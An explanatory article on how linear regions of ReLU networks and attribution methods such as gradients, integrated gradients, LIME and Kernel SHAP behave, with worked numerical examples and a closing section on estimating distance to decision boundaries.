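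But exact coefficients weren't always easy to read. A network that distinguished coats from pullovers classified 86.8 percent of test images correctly, compared with 83.9 percent for logistic regression, but its local weights were cluttered. The logistic regression's coefficients highlighted recognizable parts, such as a coat's collar and a pullover's shoulders.

### A network with two units

Consider a network with two features and two hidden units:

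h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
score = 2h₁ − 3h₂ + 0.5

At the input (1, 0.8) the two sums are 0.8 and 0.2, so both units are on. The score is then 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 3(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5, which simplifies to −x₁ + 5x₂ − 1.5. At (0.8, 1) the second sum is −0.2, so h₂ is off and the score is 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.5. The network has four regions in all.

| Region | Units on | Local weights | Local bias |
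|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ > x₂ | both | (−1, 5) | −1.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | h₁ | (2, 2) | −1.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ > x₂ | h₂ | (−3, 3) | 0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | neither | (0, 0) | 0.5 |

The two inputs are 0.28 apart, but the local weight of x₁ is −1 at the first and 2 at the second. Both values are correct, but neither describes the effect of x₁ in general. If x₁ rises from 0.8 to 1.4 while x₂ stays at 1, the score rises from 2.1 to 2.5 when x₁ reaches 1, then falls back to 2.1. With a constant weight of 2, the score would have risen by 1.2.

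At the edge between the regions, where x₁ = x₂, both formulas give 4x₁ − 1.5, so the score doesn't jump. Only the slopes change, because switching h₂ off removes the term −3(x₁ − x₂), which contributed (−3, 3) to the local weights. Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, give the general rule that when one unit switches, the change in the score's slope equals the change in the unit's own slope times the score's sensitivity to that unit. So a unit with little influence on the score barely alters the local weights when it switches.

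In the region where both units are off, the local weights are zero and the entire score of 0.5 comes from the local bias. Small changes to either feature have no effect there, but the features are still relevant to the score because their values determine which region the input is in. An explanation should therefore include the inequalities as well as the coefficients.

### How large the regions are

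The signed-distance formula for linear classifiers also gives the distance from an input to the edge of its region. Inside a region each unit's sum z is linear, so the unit switches at a distance of |z| / ‖∇z‖. The smallest of these distances is the distance to the nearest edge. At (1, 0.8) the two units' distances are 0.8/√2 = 0.57 and 0.2/√2 = 0.14, so the local weights are exact for any change to the input shorter than 0.14.

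A network can in principle have an enormous number of regions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, describe a network with only 3n + 4 units whose output is a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth, but adding a little random noise to its weights and constants removes much of this structure. They prove that for networks with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a line segment grows only in proportion to the number of units. Roughly, this is because each unit's sum crosses zero only a few times along the segment and so adds only a few edges. Özkan and Hirsch calculate the expected number of linear pieces for such networks when the input is a single feature between −1 and 1. Two hidden layers of 16 units give about 14 pieces, and two layers of 64 give about 54. Simulations closely matched both figures.

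Hanin and Rolnick also prove that, before training, the average distance from a random input to the nearest edge is at least a constant divided by the number of units. They then trained networks on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and measured this distance at 10,000 random inputs. Throughout training, the average stayed between about 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of units. For a network with 192 hidden units, that would be between 0.002 and 0.008 on the scale of the pixel values. The regions grew early in training and then shrank. Individual distances varied over many orders of magnitude, so the average is a poor estimate of the distance at any particular input.

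The distance to the nearest edge also measures only how far a region extends in its narrowest direction. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) compares four training methods on a two-feature problem and finds that the ordinary supervised classifier has the most regions and the most elongated ones. In an elongated region, some combinations of features can change by much more than this distance before the input leaves the region.

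Regions can also have many sides, and crossing any one of them switches a single unit. Gaines and Bi (2026) prove in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that, for almost all choices of weights, a region has on average at most twice as many neighbours as there are input features, however large the network. For 784 pixels, the limit on this average is 1,568. In their trained networks, regions that contained data had more neighbours on average than regions that did not.

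The theorem on distance assumes that inputs are spread evenly through the input space, but realistic images occupy only a tiny part of it. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (Tiwari and Konidaris, 2022) therefore extends the theorem to inputs on a lower-dimensional surface. The distance, now measured along the surface, is again at least a constant divided by the number of units, but the constant depends on the surface's shape. This result also assumes random weights, so it doesn't show how training affects the regions around real data.

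Özkan and Hirsch studied that question with breast cancer records, which have 30 features and a malignant or benign diagnosis. They drew straight lines between pairs of held-out patients and counted how often any of a network's 128 hidden units switched along each line. Before training, the average was about 46 switches between two malignant cases and 71 between a malignant and a benign case. Training reduced the count by 24 percent between malignant cases and by 22.5 percent between benign cases, but raised it by 19 percent between the two classes. Each of these changes went in the same direction in all 50 combinations of data split and starting weights. Even after training, the line between two malignant cases crossed about 35 edges between linear pieces, so one patient's local weights need not hold for another with the same diagnosis.

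*Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (Zhu, Lin and Tang, 2020) computes an upper limit on the number of regions in a small ball around an input by counting the units that might switch inside the ball. On shrunken images of the digits 0 and 4, the edges of the regions tended to move away from the training examples as training went on. Even so, the limits were usually higher around training examples than around arbitrary inputs.

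Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, define local complexity as the average density of region edges at inputs drawn from the data. They add slight random noise to the units' biases so that the measure does not depend on the exact position of any edge. In a network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, local complexity and the average length of the gradient both dropped late in training, and the network became more resistant to small input changes designed to alter its prediction. Patel and Montúfar also prove a bound by which few edges near the data imply small gradients on average, but they acknowledge that it may not fully explain how local complexity and gradient length change together during training.

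Experiments disagree on whether training reduces the number of edges near the data. In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) counted regions along short closed paths through shifted copies of a training image. In two kinds of image network, most of these paths crossed more regions after training than before. The experiments differ in architecture, counting method and length of training, any of which could explain the disagreement.

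### What small regions do and do not imply

When a region is small, its local weights are guaranteed to be exact only for small changes to the input. They may still be useful beyond the region's edge, because neighbouring regions may have nearly the same weights.

Suppose a network approximates the curve x² with straight pieces, each 0.1 wide. Just above x = 3 the slope is 6.1, and on the next piece it is 6.3. If the pieces are 0.01 wide, the slopes are 6.01 and 6.03. Extending the first piece to x = 3.5, where the true value is 12.25, gives 12.05 with the wide pieces and 12.005 with the narrow ones. The linear prediction is about equally good even though the pieces are ten times narrower. How far it remains useful depends on how quickly the slope changes with distance, which the number of pieces doesn't determine.

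Gamba and colleagues tested whether the number of linear regions tracks nonlinearity in trained networks. Along each path, they measured how far the network's scores deviated from straight-line interpolation between successive copies of the image. The rank correlation between this deviation and the number of regions was weak, between −0.15 and 0.27 depending on the network and training data. When they widened one type of network, the number of regions kept growing, but the deviation peaked at the width where the network could just fit all its training labels, then fell. The widest networks therefore had the most regions but were closer to linear along these paths than some narrower ones.

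They interpret this as neighbouring regions becoming more similar, which is plausible but doesn't strictly follow. A sawtooth with very small teeth stays close to a straight line even though its slope changes sign at every tooth. Scores can therefore be nearly linear even when the local weights given in an explanation change from one input to the next.

Comparing the local weights themselves is more direct. In networks with ten hidden units, Chu and colleagues found that about half of their test images had exactly the same local classifier as the most similar other image. But in the MNIST networks that Sattelberg and colleagues studied, fewer than 1 percent of inputs shared a local classifier with another input, even when the network had a single hidden layer of 128 units.

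Sattelberg and colleagues then grouped similar local classifiers and replaced each with the average of its group. With only ten groups for each of the ten digits, a large image network called Inception still classified 96.6 percent of test images correctly, down from 99.1 percent. The accuracy of another network, ResNet, fell from 98.9 to 81.7 percent. These results suggest a lot of redundancy, at least in Inception, but they don't show that a few linear models could replace the network, because the procedure chose each test image's group using that image's own local weights, which come from the original network.

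Local weights can be exact over a large region and still not show which features put the input in its class. Patel and Montúfar describe earlier experiments in which networks became almost constant around the training data late in training, with region edges concentrated near the decision boundary. In such a network, the local weights may be close to zero over a wide area, as in the two-unit example when both units are off. They would correctly show that small changes to the input don't matter, but nothing more.

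### Frozen maps and tangent models without ReLU

In a ReLU network, a frozen linear map holds the ones and zeros of the on/off pattern at their current values. These values don't change inside a region, so freezing them introduces no error there. Sattelberg and colleagues point out that the local weights are also the gradient. The frozen map with its local bias is therefore the same as the tangent model. The two generally differ in networks with factors that vary continuously with the input, such as attention weights or the sigmoid factor in Swish.

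Writing x² as x·x and freezing the first factor at 3 gives the linear model 3x. This model equals x² at x = 3, but its slope is 3, while the tangent model there, 6x − 9, has slope 6.

| | Slope | Value at 3 | Value at 3.01 | Value at 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function, x² | 6 (at x = 3) | 9 | 9.0601 | 9.61 |
| Tangent model, 6x − 9 | 6 | 9 | 9.06 | 9.6 |
| Frozen map, 3x | 3 | 9 | 9.03 | 9.3 |

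Both linear models match the function at x = 3, but the frozen map has only half the true slope. By the product rule, a function of the form a(x)·x has slope a(x) + a′(x)·x. The frozen map omits the second term, which is 3 here. In a ReLU network, that term is zero because a(x) is constant within a region.

Even closer to the input, the frozen map's error is still about half of the actual change in the function. When the step shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, that error falls only about tenfold, from 0.31 to 0.03. The tangent model's error falls a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, because the model's slope is right.

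A function with more than one feature usually has many frozen maps. For example, the product x₁x₂ equals 6 at the input (2, 3). Freezing x₁ gives 2x₂, and freezing x₂ gives 3x₁. Writing the product as ½x₁x₂ + ½x₁x₂ and freezing x₁ in one term and x₂ in the other gives 1.5x₁ + x₂.

| Linear model of x₁x₂ at (2, 3) | Weights | Value at (2, 3) | Value at (2.1, 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ frozen | (0, 2) | 6 | 6.2 |
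| x₂ frozen | (3, 0) | 6 | 6.3 |
| Half of each | (1.5, 1) | 6 | 6.25 |
| Tangent model, 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 6 | (3, 2) | 6 | 6.5 |

The true value at (2.1, 3.1) is 6.51. All three frozen maps reproduce the output at (2, 3) exactly, but the first attributes all of it to x₂, the second all of it to x₁, and the third divides it equally. Reproducing a single output puts only one condition on the weights, w·x₀ = f(x₀). With d features, that leaves d − 1 weights free as long as x₀ is not all zeros, so exact reconstruction isn't enough to choose one explanation. The same applies to the frozen maps of language models that Golden computed, where an error of one in a million shows that the arithmetic is right but doesn't justify the choice of what to freeze.

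The tangent model is unique because it must match the gradient as well as the output. But it doesn't divide the output between the features either, because its value of 6 is the sum of 6 from x₁, 6 from x₂ and −6 from a constant that belongs to neither feature.

A frozen map does correctly describe what happens when only part of the computation changes. For x², the map 3x gives the effect of changing one copy of x while the other stays at 3. Changing the input changes both copies, but a researcher with access to the inside of a network can change a value in one place and hold it fixed in another.

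## What gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP compute

Gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP all explain a single prediction by giving each feature a number. Each method defines that number in its own way, and the results differ even when the model is linear. People nevertheless often read these numbers like the coefficients of a linear classifier.

Under the lender's score, 3x₁ − 4x₂ − 1, the applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 1 (in tens of thousands of dollars) scores 4. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 5 and a debt of 2, and so scores 6.

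| Method | Income | Debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | −4 | no useful meaning |
| Gradient times input | 9 | −4 | 5, the score without its intercept |
| Integrated gradients or Kernel SHAP, relative to the average applicant | −6 | 4 | −2, the gap to the average score |

The gradient is the change in the score from one more unit of income, and gradient times input is the size of the income term in the score. The last row compares this applicant with the average one, and an income $20,000 below average lowers the score by 6 points. All three rows are correct, even though income gets a positive number in the first two and a negative number in the third.

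### Gradient and gradient times input

Software computes a neural network's gradient by applying the chain rule backwards through the layers. The gradient's entries, like the coefficients of a linear score, depend on the features' units. Multiplying each entry by the feature's value removes this dependence. In the lender example, with income in single dollars, the product is again 0.0003 × 30,000 = 9.

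The product xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ is called gradient times input. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) identifies it as a first-order Taylor attribution with a baseline of zero. The products for all the features add up to the change in score that the tangent model predicts between an all-zero input and the actual one. This prediction can be far off, because it applies the slope at the input to the whole distance. In the two-unit ReLU network described earlier, the input (1, 0.8) had local weights of (−1, 5) and a score of 1.5. Gradient times input gives −1 and 4, for a predicted change of 3. But the network's score at (0, 0) is 0.5, so the actual change is only 1.

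When a model multiplies features, gradient times input can assign them more credit in total than the change in output from the baseline. For example, let f = x₁x₂, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The gradient is (x₂, x₁), which is (1, 1) at this input, so gradient times input assigns 1 to each feature. These attributions sum to 2, but the output rises by only 1 from the baseline. Each feature gets credit for the whole product because its slope is computed with the other feature held at 1.

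*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) gives a formula that generalizes this double counting. When a function is a sum of products of powers, gradient times input gives each feature the full value of every term that contains it, multiplied by the feature's exponent in that term. A product of three features is therefore counted three times, once for each feature.

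Layer-wise relevance propagation can produce the same numbers, though its procedure looks quite different. It starts with the output and passes shares of it back through the network, layer by layer, in proportion to what each unit contributed. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that one common version, ε-LRP, is equivalent to gradient times input if the network's only nonlinear units are ReLUs.

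### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which replaces the slope at the input with an average slope. The user picks a baseline x′, such as a black image, and computes the gradient at many points on the straight line from x′ to the input x. The attribution of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line).

According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), the method's inventors found that 20 to 300 points bring the approximation within 5 percent.

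These attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Over a small fraction dα of the line, each feature changes by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)dα, so the score changes by the sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ · dα over all features. Adding up these changes from x′ to x gives the total change in the score, and adding up each feature's terms separately gives its attribution.

For f = x₁x₂, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α), where the gradient is also (α, α). The average of α between 0 and 1 is ½, so each feature gets ½, and the sum is 1, which equals f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) as required.

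In a ReLU network, the average covers the local weights of every linear region that the line crosses. In the two-unit network, the first 56 percent of the line from (0, 0) to (1, 0.8) lies in a region with weights (−3, 3), and the rest lies in the region with weights (−1, 5). The attributions are −2.11 and 3.11, which add up to the actual change in the score, 1. Most of this average comes from a region that doesn't contain the input, so the attributions don't describe how the score responds to small changes to the input.

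The result depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use a baseline of (1, 0) for the same product and get attributions of 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, because only x₂ differs between this baseline and the input.

The attribution also depends on the path. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) by raising x₁ first and then x₂ gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1, while the opposite order gives x₁ 1 and x₂ 0. Both satisfy completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) traces the straight-line version to the Aumann–Shapley method for sharing costs. Several theorems show that it is the only method with certain desirable properties, but Sarpong and Commey point out that each theorem applies only to a class of methods chosen in advance.

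### LIME

LIME, the surrogate method introduced earlier, works as follows:

1. Describe the input with on/off features that a person can understand, such as whether a word is present in a text or a patch of similar pixels (a superpixel) is visible in an image.
2. Make many perturbed copies by switching off random features, for example by deleting words or graying out patches.
3. Run the model on each copy and record the probability of the class in question.
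4. Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the input and σ is the kernel width.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using only a few features.

In the last step, Ribeiro and colleagues select features with an L1 penalty and then fit the coefficients of those features by least squares. With 5,000 perturbed copies of the input, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one prediction of an image network took about ten minutes.

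In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class.

A LIME coefficient estimates how much the probability changes when a feature is on instead of off, so it can miss anything the on/off features don't capture. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues note that showing or hiding patches of an image can't explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". They also warn that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input.

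For f = x₁x₂, with "off" meaning 0, the input has four possible copies. The output is 1 when both features are on and 0 for the other three. If all four copies have equal weight, the average output is ½ with x₁ on and 0 with x₁ off, so the least-squares coefficient of x₁ is ½. By symmetry, the coefficient of x₂ is also ½. Each feature is on in half the copies, so the two feature terms add ½ to the surrogate's average prediction. The average output is ¼, so the intercept must be −¼. The coefficients match those of integrated gradients, but the surrogate is not anchored, because it predicts ½ + ½ − ¼ = ¾ at the input, where the model outputs 1.

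The error grows as more features have to be on together. With five such features, each coefficient is 1/16, the average output with the feature on, minus 0, the average with it off. The intercept is −1/8, so when all five features are on, the surrogate predicts 3/16 while the model outputs 1.

### What LIME returns for a linear model

For tabular data, LIME divides each feature's values into ranges, by default four with equal numbers of training examples. A surrogate feature is on if its value in a perturbed copy of the input falls in the same range as in the input itself. The coefficient for income therefore describes the effect of having an income in, say, the second-lowest quarter instead of any of the others, not the effect of earning one more dollar.

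Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived the coefficients of a slightly modified version of LIME for a linear model with coefficients aⱼ, in the limit of many copies. Their formula amounts to

LIME coefficient = aⱼ × (average of xⱼ inside the input's range − average of xⱼ outside it),

where both averages use the kernel weights. The other features drop out because LIME varies each one independently. So the coefficient is proportional to the gradient, and a feature that the model ignores gets zero, apart from sampling noise.

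But the factor in brackets differs between features. Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME on the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further features that had no effect. With a kernel width of 1, LIME gave x₁ a coefficient of about 11.4 and x₂ one of about −4.1, although the function depends equally strongly on both. With a width of 0.53, only the coefficient of x₂ disappeared. At that width, the average of x₂ inside the range happened to equal the average outside it.

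This failure depends on the modified weights. A follow-up paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), analyses the default software, which weights each copy by the number of features that have left their range. The kernel width then has no effect on the coefficients of a linear model, but the number of ranges can still make a feature's coefficient zero.

Suppose a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10 and the input has the value 1. With four ranges, the input falls between 0 and 5, where the average is 2.5. The average over the other three ranges is −0.83, so the factor is the difference, 3.33. With five ranges, the input falls between −2 and 2. The average is 0 both inside and outside that range, so the LIME coefficient is zero however large aⱼ is. In an experiment with ten such features, Garreau and von Luxburg found that going from four ranges to five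 brought all the coefficients close to zero.

The factor can also be negative. With four ranges, an input of −1 falls between −5 and 0 and gets a factor of −3.33. A feature with a positive coefficient in the model would then have a positive LIME coefficient at 1 and a negative one at −1. The negative coefficient makes sense as a comparison with other values of the feature, but someone who reads it as a slope would get the direction of the effect wrong.

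All inputs that fall in the same ranges also get the same surrogate, apart from sampling noise. The model's output usually varies among these inputs, so the surrogate can't match it for every one.

LIME for text has no ranges, because its on/off features are the words themselves. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, studied linear models that use TF-IDF, a measure that is high for a word that is frequent in the text but rare in the collection as a whole. For a very wide kernel, they showed that a word's LIME coefficient is approximately

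1.36 × (the word's coefficient in the model) × (its TF-IDF value).

Apart from the constant, this is gradient times input. The constant exceeds 1 because the model rescales each text's TF-IDF vector to a fixed length, so deleting some words raises the values of the rest. The formula closely matched LIME's output on a text with 29 distinct words, even at the default kernel width.

For images, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What does LIME really see in images?*, found that the coefficient of a superpixel under a linear model is the sum, over its pixels, of

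(the pixel's coefficient) × (its value − its replacement value).

For a linear model, the kernel width does not affect LIME's coefficient for a superpixel. If LIME replaces the superpixel with black (zero), the coefficient is gradient times input, summed over the superpixel. By default, however, LIME replaces a superpixel with its average colour. If the model gives every pixel in the superpixel the same coefficient, the positive and negative differences from that average cancel and LIME's coefficient is zero. A model that relies on the superpixel's overall brightness would therefore appear to ignore it.

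### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP fits the same kind of linear model to on/off features but chooses the sample weights so that the coefficients are Shapley values from game theory. If all features start off and are switched on one at a time, a feature's Shapley value is how much the output changes when that feature is switched on, averaged over all possible orders.

The order in which features are added can change their contributions. In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) examined a model's prediction of whether a two-year-old boy in second class would survive the *Titanic*. When they added his sex, then his class, then his age, second class lowered his predicted chance of survival by 7 percentage points. When they added his age before his class, second class raised it by 48 points. In this model, the effects of age and class depend on each other. SHAP, which averages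 over the orders, gave second class a contribution of 24 points.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that weighted regression gives exactly these averages if it includes every combination of features and, with M features, gives a copy with k features on the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)],

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. The weight is infinite for k = 0 and k = M, which forces the linear model to match the output exactly when all features are off and when all are on. Kernel SHAP is therefore anchored by construction.

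For x₁x₂, this means that the intercept is 0 and the two coefficients add up to 1. The remaining two copies each have one feature on, an output of 0 and the same weight. The best fit therefore minimizes the sum of the squared coefficients, which makes each coefficient ½. Unlike the surrogate from the unweighted regression, this one predicts the correct output of 1 at the input. With five features that all have to be on, each coefficient is ⅕ by symmetry, compared with 1/16 in the unweighted regression.

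Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients both divide f(x) − f(x′) among the features, but not always in the same way. For f(x) = x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), Kernel SHAP gives each feature ½, because the output is 0 when either feature is at its baseline value. Integrated gradients gives x₁ two thirds and x₂ one third, because the output is twice as steep in x₁ as in x₂ along the straight line from the baseline to (1, 1).

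Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this linear form that add up to the model's output, are zero for features missing from the input, and never fall for a feature when a change to the model increases that feature's contribution or leaves it the same. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee all three properties.

The theorem leaves open what "off" means. Most models can't run with a feature missing, so Kernel SHAP usually fills in values from other examples and averages the outputs. For a linear model with independent features, this gives the formula behind the lender table. Before feature i's turn, its average contribution to the score is wᵢ times its mean, and afterwards it is wᵢxᵢ. The change is the same in every order, so the attribution is

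wᵢ(xᵢ − mean of xᵢ).

When features are correlated, filling in values can create inputs that never occur. Sarpong and Commey describe data in which x₂ always equals x₁, so the copies (1, 0) and (0, 1) are impossible. One can instead average only over values that are realistic given the features that are on. The two approaches agree in general only if the features are independent. With correlated features, the second approach can credit a feature that the model doesn't use, as in the earlier mortality example with body mass index.

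Evaluating every combination of features quickly becomes impractical, since 20 features have about a million combinations. Kernel SHAP therefore estimates the Shapley values from a sample of them.

### How wide "local" is

The kernel width determines what "local" means in LIME. For the product x₁x₂, LIME's coefficients can be calculated exactly. Suppose LIME multiplies a copy's weight by r for every feature that is off, where r = exp(−1/(2ν²)) and ν is the kernel width. (This is the weighting in Garreau and von Luxburg's follow-up, where the kernel has an extra factor of 2.) The weighted regression then gives the same result as an unweighted one in which each feature is independently on with probability q = 1/(1 + r). The average output is q when x₁ is on and 0 when it is off, so each coefficient is q, and the intercept is −q².

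| Kernel width ν | Each coefficient | Intercept | Prediction at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | −0.78 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.39 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.53 | −0.28 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

LIME's surrogate is x₁ + x₂ − 1, the tangent model at (1, 1), when the kernel is very narrow, and the unweighted regression when it is very wide. As the kernel widens, LIME's coefficients therefore move from the gradient to the values given by integrated gradients.

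The match with the gradient here is a coincidence. The smallest change LIME can make is to switch off one whole feature, so with a narrow kernel it measures the effect of removing each feature on its own. For x₁²x₂, removing x₁ has an effect of 1, while the gradient with respect to x₁ is 2.

In practice, LIME can't use an extremely narrow kernel, because almost all the weight would fall on copies with every feature on, which don't show what happens when a feature is off. The software also adds a small L2 penalty, which pulls the coefficients towards zero when the total weight of the other copies is tiny.

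The width can change the sign of a coefficient. Suppose a user varies a numerical feature directly, drawing copies from a normal distribution with standard deviation s around the input, and fits a straight line. The slope of the line is the average gradient over the copies. For f = x − x³ at x = 0, the gradient is 1, but its average over the copies is 1 − 3s², which is 0.97 for s = 0.1, 0.25 for s = 0.5 and −2 for s = 1. The positive slope at the input and the negative trend over the wider area are both real properties of the function.

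Changing the width can also reverse the signs of coefficients for trained models. Mardaoui and Garreau found that the word "came" in one text had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2 (the default is 0.25). *Regional Explanations* (2026) applied LIME to a random forest trained on German credit records with 20 features. A slight change in width reversed the sign of 20 percent of the coefficients.

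*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives LIME's default kernel width for tables as three quarters of the square root of the number of features and argues that this is too large to count as truly local. With the weighting used above, a copy in which every feature has left its range still has a weight of exp(−8/9) = 0.41, compared with 1 for a copy in which none has. In that paper's experiments, LIME's surrogates became less accurate as the kernel widened.

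In their follow-up, however, Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths, because narrow kernels produce coefficients that vanish or change sign. Larger widths therefore make LIME's coefficients more stable but less local. *Green LIME* (2025) selects a width for each input by rerunning LIME at many settings, but acknowledges that this is inefficient and unsuitable for models that need a lot of computation.

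Kernel SHAP has no kernel width to set. It weights each copy by the number of features that are on, and doesn't favour copies close to the input. With ten features, a copy with one feature on has the same weight as a copy with nine on, and 70 times the weight of a copy with five on. Its attributions therefore describe the model across all combinations of input and baseline values.

This matters when a model uses different features for different inputs. Suppose a model outputs x₁ if x₃ is 1 and x₂ if x₃ is 0. At the input (1, 1, 1), changing x₂ alone has no effect. But half of all on/off copies have x₃ off, and in those the output depends only on x₂. Unweighted LIME and Kernel SHAP both give ½ to x₁, ½ to x₂ and 0 to x₃. *Regional Explanations* similarly reports that LIME gave non-zero scores to a feature that the model did not use in the region containing the input. Such scores are misleading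 for someone who wants to know what would change this prediction, though they reflect what the model does over the wider set of copies.

### From formulas to trained networks

These derivations show what each method computes, but most of the simple formulas apply only to linear functions, products and small decision trees. The derivations therefore show that a method can fail on a simple model, but not how often it fails on a trained network.

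The more general theorems about LIME assume many copies. Mardaoui and Garreau's guarantee that the coefficients converge requires a number of copies that grows with exp(10/ν²), a factor of about 10⁶⁹ at the default width. Their experiments show that 5,000 copies can be enough for simple models. For more complicated models, the only way to know whether LIME's sampling is stable is to measure it.

Garreau and Mardaoui tested how well one of their results holds for image networks. If a network were linear between an image and its replacement, LIME's coefficient for each superpixel would equal the sum of the integrated gradients over its pixels. They computed both for 1,000 images per network and compared the five superpixels each method ranked highest. They measured overlap as the number of superpixels in both lists divided by the number in either, which would be about 0.05 if the superpixels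 were chosen at random.

| Networks | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer, small images | 0.99 |
| Three deeper networks, small images | 0.71 to 0.81 |
| Three large networks, realistic photographs | 0.35 to 0.43 |

The formula describes the simplest network almost perfectly and the large ones only loosely. Even where the rankings overlapped, the values were quite different. The relationship does not hold at all for random forests, whose output is constant between jumps. Their gradient is zero almost everywhere, so integrated gradients assigns zero to every pixel, while LIME can still find differences.

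In the *Titanic* example, a random forest gave the boy a 96 percent chance of survival, and LIME and SHAP disagreed on the signs for age, sex and class. LIME's values were −0.16, 0.41 and −0.03, while SHAP's were 0.41, −0.09 and 0.24. Gosiewska and Biecek suggest that the interaction between age and class may be the cause, and expect the methods to give similar results for models without interactions. But the methods can also disagree when there are no interactions. In the earlier example with five ranges, the model was linear, and LIME gave zero to a feature to which SHAP would give aⱼ × 1.

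## Reading a curved decision boundary through a flat one

People often use an explanation to find out how close an input is to being classified differently, and which changes would get it there. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change, and an engineer wants to know how small a disturbance could cause an error. For a linear classifier with coefficient vector w, the distance to the boundary is exactly |score|/‖w‖, and the shortest path to it runs along w. The same calculation with a network's gradient in place of w gives the distance to the tangent model's boundary, which may be far from the network's own.

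### The linear estimate and the repeated step

Because the tangent model is linear, the shortest step from an input x to its boundary is

r = −f(x)∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²,

and the length of r is |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖.

When the score is curved, this step usually ends somewhat off the boundary. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) therefore recomputes the gradient at the new point and steps again until the predicted class changes. With one feature, this is Newton's method for finding a zero. For the score x² − 4 and the input 3, the first step has length 5/6 and ends at 2.167, and the second ends at 2.006, near the real boundary at 2. With several classes, DeepFool applies the estimate to the difference between the current class's score and that of each other class, then steps towards the nearest of the resulting flat boundaries.

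On the image network GoogLeNet, DeepFool found class-changing perturbations that averaged 0.19 percent of the image's length (the square root of its summed squared pixel values). Each perturbation crosses a decision boundary, so the distance from the image to the nearest boundary is at most the perturbation's length. The boundary may be nearer, because DeepFool is greedy and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give no guarantee that it finds the shortest change.

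### A boundary that does not exist

The estimate can either succeed or fail on the two-unit network described earlier. The network's score is 2h₁ − 3h₂ + 0.5, where h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

At (1, 0.8) the score is 1.5 and the local weights are (−1, 5), which have length √26 = 5.10. The estimated distance to the boundary is 1.5/5.10 = 0.294. The step ends at (1.058, 0.512), where both units are still on, so the local weights still apply and the score is zero. No other part of the boundary is closer, so the estimate is correct.

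At (0.8, 1) the score is 2.1 and the local weights are (2, 2), so the estimated distance to the boundary is 2.1/2.83 = 0.742. The step lowers both features by 0.525 and ends at (0.275, 0.475), where both units are off and the score is 0.5. The tangent model's boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.75, which lies entirely outside the region where the local weights apply (x₁ + x₂ > 1).

The step can't be repeated from (0.275, 0.475), because the formula divides by the gradient, which is zero there. Searching farther in the same direction also fails, because the score never falls below 0.5 along that line. The nearest point on the real boundary is (0.904, 0.481), 0.530 from the input. Reaching it means lowering x₂ by 0.519 and raising x₁ by 0.104, even though a small increase in x₁ at the input raises the score.

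Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) point out in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* that a ReLU network's boundary consists of flat segments, and that the gradient at an input need not be perpendicular to any of them. Evaluating the network once at the end of a step along the gradient shows whether the step reached the boundary. If the score there is zero, it did, though another boundary point may be nearer to the input.

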